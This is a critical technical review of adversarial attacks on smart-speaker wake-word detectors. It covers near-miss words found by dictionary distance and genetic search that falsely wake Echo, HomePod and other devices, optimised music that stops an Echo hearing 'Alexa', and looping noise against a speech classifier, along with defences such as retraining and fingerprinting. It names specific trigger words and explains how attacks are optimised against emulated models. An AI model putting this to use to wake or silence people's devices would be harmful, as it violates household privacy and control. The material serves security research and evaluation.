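Schönherr and colleagues also gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo and read its detector's scores, which run from 0 to 1. The device wakes when the score exceeds 0.57. It records scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses and sends no audio. While the device is playing music or in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43.

The lower threshold presumably helps the Echo detect its wake word over the sound of its own loudspeaker. It also means a similar-sounding word that scores 0.5 would wake the device during a song but not in a quiet room.

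About half of the accidental triggers also passed the check in the cloud, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's check was much stricter and accepted only 8 of 197. The Echo uploaded at least one to two seconds of sound even when the cloud rejected a trigger, and the upload could easily last ten seconds or more when the cloud accepted it. Nearly all the devices kept their light on while uploading audio. The exception was the Xiaomi speaker, which seemed to upload near misses for a second check without lighting up. A test that relies on light sensors would not count those uploads.

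Such recordings led to class actions in the United States. Apple agreed around the start of 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a case over Siri, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and neither case reached a verdict.

### Predicting near-miss words

Playing television for days finds only the near-miss words that scriptwriters happened to use. Schönherr and colleagues therefore tried to predict them from a pronouncing dictionary. They used a weighted Levenshtein distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of speech sounds into another:

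L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted sounds, N is the number of sounds in the wake word, and s, d and i are weights. To fit the weights, the team had ten synthetic voices say 50,000 English words to the speakers and recorded 826 triggers. They fitted the distance only to the 255 triggers that it could plausibly explain, so the fit gives little information about the other 571.

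The best weights were s = 1.46 for replacing a sound, d = 1.30 for leaving one out and i = 0.24 for adding one. Replacing or leaving out a sound thus counts at least five times as much as adding one. Compared with the six sounds of "Alexa" (AX, L, EH, K, S, AX), "a lesson" lacks the K and has an extra N, so it scores (1.30 + 0.24) / 6 = 0.26. "Election" has SH in place of S and an extra N, so it scores (1.46 + 0.24) / 6 = 0.28. A word with two sounds replaced would score 0.49. Without weights, all three would score 0.33.

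The full version also gives each speech sound its own weight, so that replacing a vowel with a similar vowel adds little to the distance. Of the 100 dictionary words closest to "Alexa" by this measure, 24 woke the device, compared with 9 for the unweighted distance. The number rose from 17 to 32 for "Computer" but fell from 13 to 10 for "Cortana". Applied to transcripts of the dinner parties, the full version also found phrases that people would be unlikely to guess, such as "my cereal" for "Hey Siri" and "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon".

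### FakeWake's search

A text-to-speech program can pronounce any string of letters, including ones that aren't in a dictionary. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2021) used this in *FakeWake* to search for near-miss words, which they call fuzzy words. Two members of the team had already worked on LeakyPick, a device that found 89 unexpected wake words for an Echo Dot (Mitev, 2025, *Information Leakage Attacks and Defenses in the IoT Domain*).

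In this black-box attack, the attacker owns a speaker of the same type as the target, can play it as many sounds as they like, and sees only whether its light comes on. Improving a sound therefore takes trial and error. Chen and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of the previous ones:

1. The program starts with the wake word itself, some similar words and some random strings. A purely random start failed, because almost none of the strings woke a device and too few survived to produce the next generation.
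2. A loudspeaker plays each candidate ten times, and a light sensor counts how often the device wakes.
3. The program keeps the candidates that offer the best combinations of a high wake-up rate and a large difference from the wake word.
4. It changes single letters of the survivors or joins the beginning of one to the end of another, then returns to step 2. Crossing "alexa" with "olive", for example, can produce "alive" and "olexa".

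Without the difference requirement in step 3, the search would drift back to "Alexa", which wakes the device every time. The program drops a candidate only if another is better on both wake rate and distance. For example, it keeps both a word that works 6 times in 10 at a distance of 0.3 and a word that works every time at a distance of 0.1. It drops a word that works 5 times in 10 at a distance of 0.2, because the first word is better on both measures.

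For English, the distance between two words with m and n speech sounds is:

dist = (D + I + 2·Σ δ) / (m + n)

D and I again count deletions and insertions, and δ measures how much a sound differs from its replacement, on a scale from 0 to 1. If S and SH differ by 0.1, the distance from "Alexa" to "election" is (1 + 0.2) / 13 = 0.09. The words that woke the two Amazon devices had a mean distance of 0.15.

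Chinese needs a different scheme, in which the program represents the four syllables of a wake word as 12 numbers. Each syllable gets three numbers, one each for its opening consonant (or none), its vowel part and its tone. There are 24 options for the consonant, 37 for the vowel part and 4 for the tone, so one syllable has 3,552 combinations and four syllables have about 160 trillion. Many of these are unpronounceable, and the program removes them.

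### 965 words for eight speakers

| Speaker | Wake word | Near-miss words found | Woke the device at least 8 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliGenie | tiān māo jīng líng | 322 | 179 |
| Amazon Echo Dot | Alexa | 130 | 85 |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 127 | 73 |
| Xiaomi | xiǎo ài tóng xué | 108 | 79 |
| Tencent | jiǔ sì èr líng | 84 | 35 |
| Google Nest Mini | Hey Google | 79 | 40 |
| Baidu | xiǎo dù xiǎo dù | 63 | 6 |
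| Apple HomePod | Hey Siri | 52 | 24 |

Of the 965 words, 521 woke a device very reliably. "Ilexsar" and "ileqsar" woke the Echo every time, and "hey sirr e" always woke the HomePod. Some of the Chinese phrases look very different from the original wake word. For example, "qiāng bāi dōng sè" always woke the Xiaomi speaker, whose wake word is "xiǎo ài tóng xué".

Chen and colleagues report a search time of four hours and compare it with the 13 days of audio in the Bochum study. Playing each of the 965 successful words ten times takes 9,650 plays, or one every 1.5 seconds over four hours, without counting any failures. Either the speakers were searched in parallel, or four hours is the time for each speaker. The comparison is also loose, because the Bochum study measured how often real programmes wake a device, whereas FakeWake produced strings that almost nobody says.

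The team played all the words in one male synthetic voice, 20 centimetres from the device in a quiet room. They then varied the conditions and concluded that the reliable words mostly stayed reliable, but their figures show large exceptions. With a female voice, the average wake-up rate of the reliable words fell from 96% to 65% on the Echo, though only to 91% on the Google speaker. Added noise that the paper compares to soft music or a whisper cut the rate on the Echo Dot from 96% to 11%. Slower speech cut it on the HomePod from 94% to 3%. An attacker playing these words across a living room could expect considerably lower success rates than those in the table.

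An activation attack also requires that listeners do not hear the sound as the wake word. Chen and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to rate the 20 words on each speaker's list that were most distant from its wake word, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar). The average was above 3 for most speakers and above 4 for Xiaomi, but only about 3 for the Echo. The other words on each list probably sound more like the wake word, since the volunteers rated only the most distant ones. The volunteers also knew which wake word to compare each sound with, which makes a resemblance easier to hear than it would be for someone half-listening to a video.

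Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide such words in music or video clips, but they tested the words only in isolation. An Echo's light comes on before the cloud check finishes, so some of the 965 words may wake the device briefly without letting an attacker give a command.

### The "ks" in "Alexa"

Chen and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a near-miss word fool the detector. They could not inspect the inner workings of commercial detectors, so they trained a set of small decision trees to predict from a word's speech sounds whether it would wake the device. This proxy was right for 86% to 95% of words and was least accurate for the Echo.

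They then split each prediction into contributions from the individual sounds, using a method called SHAP:

y = y₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

Here y is the prediction for one word, y₀ is the average prediction, and each f is how much one feature of the word adds to or subtracts from that average. The sounds that contributed the most were the K and S in "Alexa", "ài" in "xiǎo ài tóng xué", and, for AliGenie, the "ian" in "tiān". Chen and colleagues argue that when a detector relies on such a short snippet, an attacker can change everything else, which would explain why AliGenie had the most near-miss words.

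However, the contributions describe the proxy, which only imitates how the Echo responded to one collection of words. Many of those words are similar, such as "ileksur", "ilexsur" and "ileqsur", because the genetic algorithm derived them from the same earlier words. They may therefore share a snippet that isn't essential. "Ilebser" has no K and still woke the Echo 7 times in 10. The Bochum team's "a lesson" has no K either, and their "a letter", which also passed Amazon's cloud check, has neither a K nor an S. The "ks" probably does matter a lot, since 86% of the Echo's near-miss words contained the proxy's top-ranked feature, but a match in the other sounds can evidently make up for its absence. Playing the Echo pairs of words that differ only in the "ks" would test the claim directly.

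The two studies also seem to disagree about Levenshtein distance. It predicted near-miss words reasonably well in the Bochum study, but Chen and colleagues found that it hardly separated the words that woke a device from those that did not. The genetic algorithm was designed to keep words that were far from the wake word, which may explain the disagreement because it removes much of the difference in distance between the two groups.

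### Retraining on near-miss words

One of the two remedies *FakeWake* proposes is to send any sound that contains a decisive snippet to a larger speech recogniser for checking. For most smart speakers, the three highest-ranked snippets covered about 90% or more of the near-miss words, but for Xiaomi they covered only 66%. Ordinary words such as "books" and "next" also contain the snippet "ks", so the larger recogniser would have to run often.

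The other remedy is to add near-miss words to the training data, labelled as other speech. Chen and colleagues tested this on Precise, an open-source detector from the Mycroft project, because they could not retrain a commercial one. They trained it on five wake words, retrained it with near-miss words drawn from a list of 498 dictionary words, and tested it on 49,822 other words.

| Wake word | Dictionary words accepted before retraining | After retraining |
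|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 22.89% | 0.25% |
| Athena | 17.67% | 1.18% |
| Hi Xiaowen | 11.65% | 0.20% |
| Computer | 10.04% | 0.02% |
| Hi Mia | 5.62% | 0.00% |

According to the paper's introduction, the retrained detectors rejected more than 97% of near-miss words. In this test, the number of words accepted as "Alexa" fell from about 11,400 to about 125, a 99% reduction. The reduction for "Athena" was 93%.

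The detector was unusually weak before retraining. Its "Alexa" version had been trained on 296 recordings of the wake word and 399 recordings of human and environmental noise. With no other words among the negative examples, it was not trained to distinguish "Alexa" from other speech, and it accepted more than a fifth of the dictionary. All the commercial speakers in the Bochum test together produced 826 triggers from 50,000 words, so at most 1.7% of the words triggered any of them. Retraining added other words as negative examples, which any manufacturer's training data would already contain, so a commercial detector is unlikely to improve as much.

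Chen and colleagues also report that retraining improved accuracy on ordinary test clips. For "Alexa", the miss rate fell from 6.85% to 5.48%. These percentages match 5 and 4 misses among 73 recordings, a difference of one clip. The team did not rerun the genetic search on the retrained detectors, which would have shown whether an attacker could find new words that wake them.

### The cost in ordinary misses

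A larger experiment found that retraining can make a detector worse at its normal job. *Generating Adversarial Samples for Training Wake-Up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used the Chinese wake word "ni hao, mi ya" ("hello, Mia"). Its "adversarial samples" are confusable speech, such as "ni hao" alone or "hao mi ya". They were not computed to fool a particular model, so the results do not show how a detector would respond to the adversarial sounds used in attacks.

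They generated training examples by joining syllables cut from real recordings, synthesising the phrases in many voices, and covering 40% to 60% of a real wake word with noise. For testing, they recorded about 16,000 real examples from 30 new speakers. The table gives miss rates.

| Training data | Ordinary speech, 1 false alarm per hour | With confusable phrases, 20 false alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
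| Real recordings only | 0.42% | 68.60% |
| Plus joined syllables | 1.67% | 46.05% |
| Plus synthetic speech | 1.37% | 38.54% |
| Plus partly covered wake words | 0.33% | 63.63% |
| Plus all three | 3.29% | 16.87% |
| Plus all three, with domain information | 0.52% | 9.81% |

The miss rate in the top row is 68.60% because the test allows only 20 false alarms per hour. A threshold high enough to keep false alarms from confusable phrases within that limit also rejects most real wake words.

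Adding all three kinds of generated speech reduced these misses by three-quarters but made misses on ordinary speech eight times as common. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the difference between generated and real speech. They trained a second network to distinguish real, synthetic and joined recordings, and added its output to the detector's input so that the detector could adjust for the source of a clip. The miss rate on ordinary speech then returned almost to its original level.

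The generated training phrases followed the same 12 patterns as the test phrases. The improvement therefore shows that a detector can learn to reject the kinds of confusing phrases its developers have listed, but not how it would handle phrases they had not thought of. FakeWake's genetic search looks for such phrases.

### Broadcasts that contain the wake word

Companies also try to keep their own advertisements and presentations from waking customers' devices. This audio contains the actual wake word, so a better detector would not help. MacRumors' *Apple Cut Frequencies in WWDC Keynote to Prevent Siri Activations* (2026) reports that viewers of Apple's June 2026 keynote found gaps in the sound whenever someone said "Siri". Apple appears to have removed the frequency bands at 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilohertz, which carry important parts of the word. People can still understand the word from the remaining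 frequencies, but the detector receives log-mel energies with several bands nearly empty.

Several viewers reported that their devices woke anyway. MacRumors does not explain why, but detectors trained to work through noise and room echo may tolerate some missing frequency bands. MacRumors also mentions a 2017 finding that Amazon used a similar technique in television commercials for Alexa.

Amazon has another method that leaves the broadcast unchanged. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo stores 50 acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of particular recordings, most of them current advertisements for Amazon products. Before streaming audio to the cloud, the device compares the sound with these fingerprints, and Amazon's servers then check it against a larger set. About 40 new fingerprints arrive each week. The matching is imperfect, since the Echo sometimes reported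 advertisements that were not in its database. The Echo also periodically uploads its matches, which the team warns could reveal what a household watches.

Amazon has no fingerprint of live television in advance. Because a broadcast reaches thousands of homes at once, Amazon can instead look for many devices waking to the same sound at the same moment and tell them all to stop. A near-miss word that an attacker plays in a single home matches no stored fingerprint and does not wake many devices at once.

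## An attack on Alexa built on an emulated model

FakeWake's genetic search finds words that wake a device, whereas Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Music*, created background music that keeps an Amazon Echo from detecting "Alexa". They generated the music using their own emulation of Amazon's detector, then played it from a laptop in a room with a real Echo. The Echo detected 92% of wake words without the music and 10% with it. To their knowledge, this was the first real-world adversarial attack on the wake-word detector of a commercial assistant.

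A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, thought the attack by Li and colleagues posed little risk, because a device that stays silent cannot leak private speech or carry out an unauthorised command. The reviewer still found suppression technically more interesting than activation, which anyone can do by playing a recording of the wake word. Li and colleagues are more concerned about cars, where an assistant that stops responding could distract the driver.

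### An outsider's copy of the detector

Li and colleagues built an emulated model to estimate how each small change in the music affects the Echo's score. An attacker could also estimate this by playing the Echo a very large number of slightly different sounds, but the researchers considered that impractical.

They modeled their design on the highway network that Guo and colleagues at Amazon had published a year earlier. The emulated model covers only the first stage of detection, which is enough for an attack that keeps Alexa from detecting its wake word.

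Amazon had not published any weights or recordings, so Li and colleagues had to get their training data elsewhere. They pretrained the network on three public speech collections: Fisher and Switchboard (telephone conversations) and TED-LIUM (TED talks). They then recorded four men and six women saying "Alexa" ten times each, with as much variation in tone and pitch as possible. Four of the ten were native English speakers. By changing the volume, tempo and speed, they turned these 100 recordings into 2,000.

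Li and colleagues took the speech without the wake word from LJ Speech, a public collection of recordings of one person reading aloud. They used it both for the background and for the words the detector should reject. To make training clips, they added wake words and other speech to ten-second backgrounds at random points.

In this part of the training, ten voices said the wake word and one voice said almost everything else, so the network could partly learn to tell voices apart instead of words. Mismatched synthetic voices can cause the same problem. Pretraining on many voices makes it less likely, but if the test clips use the same reader, the test cannot show whether it occurred.

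### What the program maximises

The program looks for the notes θ that maximise this quantity:

E[ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) − α · M(x, δ) ]

Here x is a clip of speech and y is its correct label, either "wake word" or "not the wake word". The music is δ, and θ is the pitch and volume of each note. The length of each note is fixed. The sum x + δ is the speech mixed with the music, t adds simulated room echo, and f is the emulated model.

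L is the same kind of loss that developers lower during training by changing a detector's weights. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the notes to raise the loss.

E is an average over many clips and many simulated rooms. An attacker does not know who will call the device or how they will say the word, so one piece of music has to work for many voices and pronunciations. A melody that completely blocks one speaker in ten but has no effect on the others scores poorly.

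M is a penalty for music that stands out. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression uses to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear. For each frequency k, a model of human hearing gives the level η(k) below which the speech hides other sounds. The penalty is the average amount by which the music's level p(k) exceeds it:

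M = average over k of max{ p(k) − η(k), 0 }

If the music exceeds the masking level by 10 decibels at one frequency and by 2 at another, and stays below it at a third, M is (10 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 4. The factor α sets how much attack strength the program gives up to reduce this penalty.

The penalty cannot make the music inaudible in practice. Speech masks the music only while someone is speaking, and the music also has to play before they start. In the loudest tests, the music was as loud as the speech. The attack is inconspicuous only if people take it for ordinary background music, and another reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues, a progressive-metal guitarist, doubted that many people would choose to listen to it. The reviewer found it quite loud and thought it sounded more like steel drums than a guitar.

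A synthesiser that imitates a plucked string turns the notes into sound. Its output changes smoothly with the pitch and volume of each note, so the program can trace the effect of a note on the loss in two steps:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂δ · ∂δ/∂θ

The first factor is the effect of the sound wave on the emulated model's loss, and the second is the effect of the note on the sound wave. The program then uses projected gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the notes slightly to raise the loss and moves any note outside the permitted range back inside it. The permitted pitches were those of a piano keyboard. The attacker has little freedom because the program can change only two numbers per note, while an attack on the raw sound can change 16,000 samples a second.

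The room simulation seems to have been essential, because Li and colleagues report that the music lost its effect when they left out the echo, although they give no figures. They simulated the same distances and angles they later used in the physical tests, so those tests show how well the music works in positions it was tuned for. The objective as written also applies the same echo to the speech and the music, even though the person and the laptop were in different places.

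The attack's objective rewards both misses and false alarms, because the model's loss rises when it fails to fire on a clip with the wake word or fires on a clip without it. One reviewer suspected that the paper focused on suppression only after the attack turned out to be better at causing misses than false alarms.

### Tests on a real Echo

Li and colleagues ran the physical tests in a home, with the laptop 4.7 to 7.7 feet (1.4 to 2.3 metres) from the Echo. A man and a woman took turns calling from 4.2 to 10.2 feet (1.3 to 3.1 metres) away. The laptop was in the same direction as the caller, at a right angle or on the opposite side. The calls averaged 70 dBA (decibels weighted towards the frequencies people hear best). The team also tried two other sets of loudspeakers but reported only the results from the laptop's speakers, which worked best.

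| Detector and test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated model, audio files, no attack | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.955 | 4,000 |
| Emulated model, over the air, no attack | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.934 | 100 |
| Echo, over the air, no attack | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.925 | 100 |
| Emulated model, audio files, with the music | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.117 | 4,000 |
| Emulated model, over the air, with the music | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.110 | 100 |
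| Echo, over the air, with the music | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.110 | 100 |

The wake words in the 4,000 file-test samples appear to come from the same 100 recordings, so the samples are less informative than 4,000 separate recordings would be.

Any sound as loud as the speaker's voice might interfere with a detector, so the comparison with ordinary music matters more than the drop in recall. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of sound that they had not optimised, with the laptop 7.7 feet away and the sound at 70 dBA. The Echo answered 89 of 90 calls during random melodies from the same synthesiser, 86 of 90 during random single notes, and 89 of 90 during popular guitar pieces from YouTube. It answered only 14 of 90 during the optimised music at the same distance and loudness. Small samples cannot explain a gap this large, and neither can the synthesiser's guitar-like sound, since the random melodies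 had the same sound.

The comparison does not fully establish that the music exploits an error in the learned model. Two pieces can have the same overall loudness while one has much more of its energy at the frequencies that distinguish the sounds of "Alexa". The optimisation could have found such a piece, which would then work partly by drowning out the word. Playing the optimised notes in a different order would be a closer control, because the loudness and the mix of frequencies would stay nearly the same. A reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues suggested another control, music optimised to be as loud as possible while disturbing the detector as little as possible. The difference between its effect on the detector and that of the attack music would show how much depends on the particular notes.

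The Echo answered 264 of 270 calls (98%) while the unoptimised sounds played, but 92% in the main test without music. The music is unlikely to have improved detection, so the two tests probably differed in the callers, the positions or something else. Changes of a few percentage points between these tests therefore mean little.

The Echo answered none of 90 calls when the music began one second before the wake word, and all 90 when it began one second after. A spoken "Alexa" lasts about 0.7 seconds, so in the second case the word was probably over before the music started. These tests do not establish how much of the word the music has to cover. An attacker who does not know when someone will call has to play the music continuously. When Li and colleagues did this, the Echo answered 4 of 90 calls.

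### Loudness and distance

Li and colleagues also varied the loudness of the music and the positions of the laptop and the caller, and tested ten calls in each of 108 combinations. The table shows the totals for each loudness and laptop distance.

| Loudness of the music | Answered, laptop at 4.7 ft | At 6.2 ft | At 7.7 ft | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 20 of 270 (7%) |
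| 60 dBA | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 27 of 270 (10%) |
| 50 dBA | 15 of 90 | 22 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 62 of 270 (23%) |
| 40 dBA | 33 of 90 | 35 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 107 of 270 (40%) |

The Echo answered more calls as the music became quieter or moved further away, as expected if the music was causing the misses. The recall of 0.10 in the main test matches the results at 60 and 70 dBA, and at 40 dBA the Echo answered about four times as many calls. Position mattered less than loudness. Across all loudness levels, the Echo answered 16% of calls when the laptop and the caller were in the same direction and 23% when they were on opposite sides, where separating the two sounds should be easiest for its seven microphones.

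The result at 40 dBA is the most surprising. Music at that level is 30 decibels below the voice, or a thousandth of its power, yet it blocked 60% of the calls. In the laboratory recordings of *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, a detector missed only 26.7% of wake words when the noise had ten times the power of the speech. The detectors and recordings differ, but relative to the speech, that noise was 10,000 times as powerful as the quietest music Li and colleagues tested at 40 dBA. Li and colleagues add that the music was not effective below 40 dBA, but they give no figures. A sudden drop from 60% just below that level would be unusual, since the attack's effect declined gradually between 70 and 40 dBA.

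The stated levels may not describe what reached the Echo. Li and colleagues used a decibel meter to make sure that the music was never louder than the spoken wake word. If they measured both sounds at the same distance from their sources, the music could still have been louder at the device, because sound from a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. For a laptop 4.7 feet away and a caller 10.2 feet away, the difference is:

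20 · log₁₀(10.2 / 4.7) ≈ 6.7 decibels

The music would then reach the Echo with nearly five times the power of the voice. With the laptop at 7.7 feet and the caller at 4.2 feet, the voice would be stronger by 5.3 decibels. Sound reflecting around the room would make both differences smaller. These differences could account for part of the effect of distance, but they cannot explain the result at 40 dBA, where the music would have been weaker than the voice in every position.

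The room was also unusually quiet, with a background level of 20 dBA. The background in an ordinary living room can easily be as loud as the quietest music in the test. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues show an earlier adversarial noise, made by other researchers, that stopped working when a fish tank and a clock were running in the home. They do not report testing their own music against such household sounds.

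### Ten calls in each position

The Echo answered 0 of 10 calls in many positions, which may look like a perfect attack. But ten calls are too few to show this. If the Echo answers each call with probability p, the chance that it answers none of the ten is (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p for which this chance is 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.31

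A true rate of almost one answer in three could therefore still produce 0 of 10. Pooling the positions gives much narrower ranges. With 270 calls at each loudness, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 11% at 70 dBA and from about 34% to 46% at 40 dBA. These intervals are far apart, so the effect of loudness is not due to small samples.

These calculations treat the calls as independent, but the calls appear not to have been. At 40 dBA, the Echo answered 3, 4 or 5 of the ten calls in all 27 positions. If the calls were independent and each had a 40% chance of an answer, the counts would mostly range from 1 to 7, and all 27 would fall between 3 and 5 less than once in 10,000 experiments. This may be because the outcome depended heavily on who was calling. The man and the woman each made five calls in each position. If the Echo answered most of one person's calls and hardly any of the other's,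 the totals would vary much less between positions. The 270 calls would then mainly show how the Echo responds to two voices, and another household might see quite different rates.

The timing tests also suggest that conditions varied. With the laptop at 7.7 feet and the music at 70 dBA, the Echo answered 4 of 90 calls during the continuous music, compared with 14 of 90 in the position tests. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Li and colleagues do not explain it, but the music may have covered the wake word less completely in some of the position tests.

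The gap between the optimised music and the other sounds is so wide that none of this undermines the main finding. But the exact percentages apply only to one home, one device and two callers.

### False alarms that the text calls uncommon

The reported precision implies that the music also caused many false alarms. With a recall of 0.10, the Echo accepts 10 of 100 wake words, and a precision of 0.11 then gives the number of false alarms, F:

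F = 10 / 0.11 − 10 ≈ 81

Without the music, the same calculation gives 92 / 0.93 − 92, or about 7 false alarms. By these figures, the music raised the number of false alarms more than tenfold. With it playing, an Echo would hardly ever have responded to its wake word, but would have woken by mistake almost as often as someone called it. Yet Li and colleagues write that false positives were relatively uncommon, directly after noting that precision fell even more than recall.

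The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the number of false alarms had stayed at 7, precision would have been 10 / 17, or 59%, and F1 would have been 17% instead of 11%. The published F1 scores do not resolve the discrepancy, because the three scores under attack do not quite match the values calculated from the published precision and recall. For example, a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 0.10 give an F1 of 0.105, but the table lists 0.110. The three scores without the attack do match.

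The conclusion about suppression holds whichever statement is right, because recall counts only the wake words. But the difference would matter to an attacker, because music that only stops a device from responding might go unnoticed for some time, while music that also makes its light come on repeatedly would quickly attract attention.

### Similar recall does not show similar decisions

Li and colleagues describe their copy as a high-fidelity emulation of Alexa's detector, and their paper's meta-review also calls the assistant "well-emulated". The main evidence is that the two detectors had almost the same recall over the air, 0.91 and 0.92.

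With 100 samples each, these figures are compatible with a true difference of about 8 percentage points. Even if they were exact, they would not show that the detectors accept and reject the same wake words. Suppose that both detectors receive the same 100 calls, and that m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates. The share of calls on which they agree, A, must lie within these limits:

1 − (m₁ + m₂) ≤ A ≤ 1 − |m₁ − m₂|

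The emulated model misses 9% of calls and the Echo misses 8%, so they could agree on anywhere from 83% to 99% of calls. Agreement is 99% if the emulated model misses every call that the Echo misses, and 83% if the two never miss the same call. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.91 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.08 = 84% of calls, so even 84% agreement could mean that the copy had learned nothing about which calls the Echo misses.

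An attacker could measure how often the emulated model agrees with Alexa's own detector by playing the same recordings to both and comparing the results for each one. Difficult recordings, such as mumbled wake words and words that sound like "Alexa", would be the most useful, because almost any two working detectors agree on a clear "Alexa" in a quiet room.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms in ordinary use. In a plot of misses against false alarms, Li and colleagues draw Alexa as a flat line because Amazon does not publish its false-alarm rate. The curve for the emulated model covers false-alarm rates of about 1% to 1.8%, if the axis values are fractions. (Both axes are labelled as percentages, but the values for misses only make sense as fractions.) If the rate applies to ten-second clips like those made for training, this comes to between 3.6 and 6.5 false alarms an hour. If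 it applies to single frames, the number is much higher. In the Bochum test, television, news and recorded speech woke the devices listening for "Alexa" about once every three hours. The emulated model therefore probably triggered much more easily than the real detector, and its recall would have been lower at the Echo's false-alarm rate.

The music's success against the Echo is better evidence than the matching recall that the emulated model resembles Amazon's, because it suggests that the two detectors share at least one weakness. It does not show that the attack needed a faithful copy, because the paper reports no test of music computed on a cruder model, or of the same music on another company's assistant. If the music also stopped a device from detecting "Hey Siri", the explanation would have to be more general than the emulated model's similarity to Amazon's.

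### The course report of spring 2019

In spring 2019, Li and two classmates described an earlier version of the attack in a report for a university course. They used the same 100 recordings and the same network design, but all their reported results came from audio files. The emulated model's recall was 0.98 without an attack and 0.10 with the music. In the abstract, they claim that the music worked reasonably well against a real Alexa, but in the section on future work, they list playing it over the air as a remaining goal.

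The course report also includes an attack that could change the sound wave freely instead of composing music. It reduced recall only to 0.28. This is unexpected, because an attack that can change every sample should do at least as well as one restricted to guitar notes if both may be equally loud. The music was probably louder, because it was penalized only for exceeding the masking level, while the free attack was penalized for every change to the original recording. The report does not compare the two levels.

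The report gives an "AUC" of 0.997 for the emulated model without an attack and 0.15 with the music. If this is the usual area under the curve that plots accepted wake words against false alarms, a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A value of 0.15 would mean that, with the music playing, the model usually gave other sounds a higher score than the wake word. An attack that lowered the scores of wake-word clips and raised those of other clips would have this effect. The lower AUC therefore supports the low precision in the conference paper, at least for the emulated model and audio files.

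Li and his classmates described their copy more cautiously than the later conference paper does. They noted that they had far fewer recordings than Amazon and had to guess parts of the design. They also could not compare their detector directly with Amazon's, because Guo and colleagues had published only relative error rates. To compensate, they proposed adjusting the music based on how the target itself responds. The conference paper adds the tests on a real Echo but still uses 100 wake-word recordings.

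### An always-on noise from the same year

In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) designed a suppression sound that also had to work at any moment. The sound is a faint noise that an attacker plays in a loop. They had full access to the model they attacked, a convolutional network that sorts one-second clips from Speech Commands into 35 words.

Li and colleagues maximised the error on the correct answer. Gong and colleagues instead made the network's units respond strongly to everything, so that the useful responses no longer stood out. Their program minimises this loss, with a limit on the size of the noise ε:

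L(ε) = −log( l₁ · l₂ · … · l_K )

Here l₁ to l_K are the average strengths of the responses in K layers of the network. The loss falls as these responses grow, and it can be computed without knowing which word a clip contains. While computing the noise, Gong and colleagues repeatedly shifted it in time by random amounts, so that its effect would not depend on starting at the same moment as the word.

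On audio files, the network normally misclassified 3.4% of clips. The attack's noise, 33 decibels below the peaks of the speech, raised this to 75% when it was aligned with the clip and to 63% when it was not. Random noise of the same strength raised it to 24%. Poor alignment weakened the attack much less than Li and colleagues' timing results might suggest, because the looping noise always covered the whole word.

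In the over-the-air test, a phone next to the microphone played the attack while a second phone or a portable loudspeaker about 30 centimetres away played 100 recorded words. The table shows the share of words the network misclassified.

| Speech played by | Limit on the noise | No noise | Random noise | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.01 | 37% | 37% | 68% |
| Portable loudspeaker | 0.01 | 20% | 36% | 72% |
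| Phone | 0.02 | 37% | 48% | 78% |
| Portable loudspeaker | 0.02 | 20% | 48% | 74% |

The attack caused only part of the highest error rate, 78%. In the same setting, the network misclassified 37% of words without any noise and 48% with random noise, so computed noise added 30 percentage points over random noise. A second experiment shows why the comparison with random noise is needed. On a speech recogniser with a word error rate of 24%, random noise alone raised the rate to as much as 93%, so computed noise could not raise it much further.

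Gong and colleagues describe the noise as imperceptible but acknowledge that someone close to the attacking phone can hear it. Its level at the microphone is also uncertain, because the 33-decibel figure applies to the audio files, and in the room the attacking phone was much closer to the microphone than the source of the speech was.

The study suggests that one continuous sound can disrupt the recognition of words the attacker doesn't know in advance. It does not show that such a sound would work on a model the attacker has never had access to, and making a network mistake one of 35 words for another is different from making a device miss its wake word. A faint hiss also multiplied the research network's errors on audio files by seven, while the Echo still answered almost every call during ordinary music as loud as the caller's voice. Success against a small research network is therefore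 weak evidence that an attack would work on a commercial device.

### Whether the music would still work

Li and colleagues targeted the wake-word detector partly because they believed that it is harder to update, and updated much less often, than the speech recognisers on companies' servers. According to the paper, assistant makers retrain those recognisers very frequently, so an attack on them would soon stop working. If they are right, music that works against the detector once could keep working for a long time.

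The source for this claim is a keynote by Björn Hoffmeister at an Alexa science event in Pittsburgh on 30 May 2019. Hoffmeister was in a position to know, having co-authored several of Amazon's papers on wake-word detection. But readers cannot easily check a talk, and the paper does not state how often the detector was updated. Li and colleagues had given no source for the claim in the course report, and two of the reviewers had asked them to support it. The claim is also only relative to the cloud models, which Li and colleagues said in the course report were retrained once a week, so a detector that changed every few months would still count as rarely updated.

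Amazon can at least send data to the devices often. Schönherr and colleagues found that an Echo received about 40 new acoustic fingerprints a week. These downloads do not show that the model changed as well. A detector is much harder to replace than fingerprints because the manufacturer has to test it again for misses and false alarms before shipping it.

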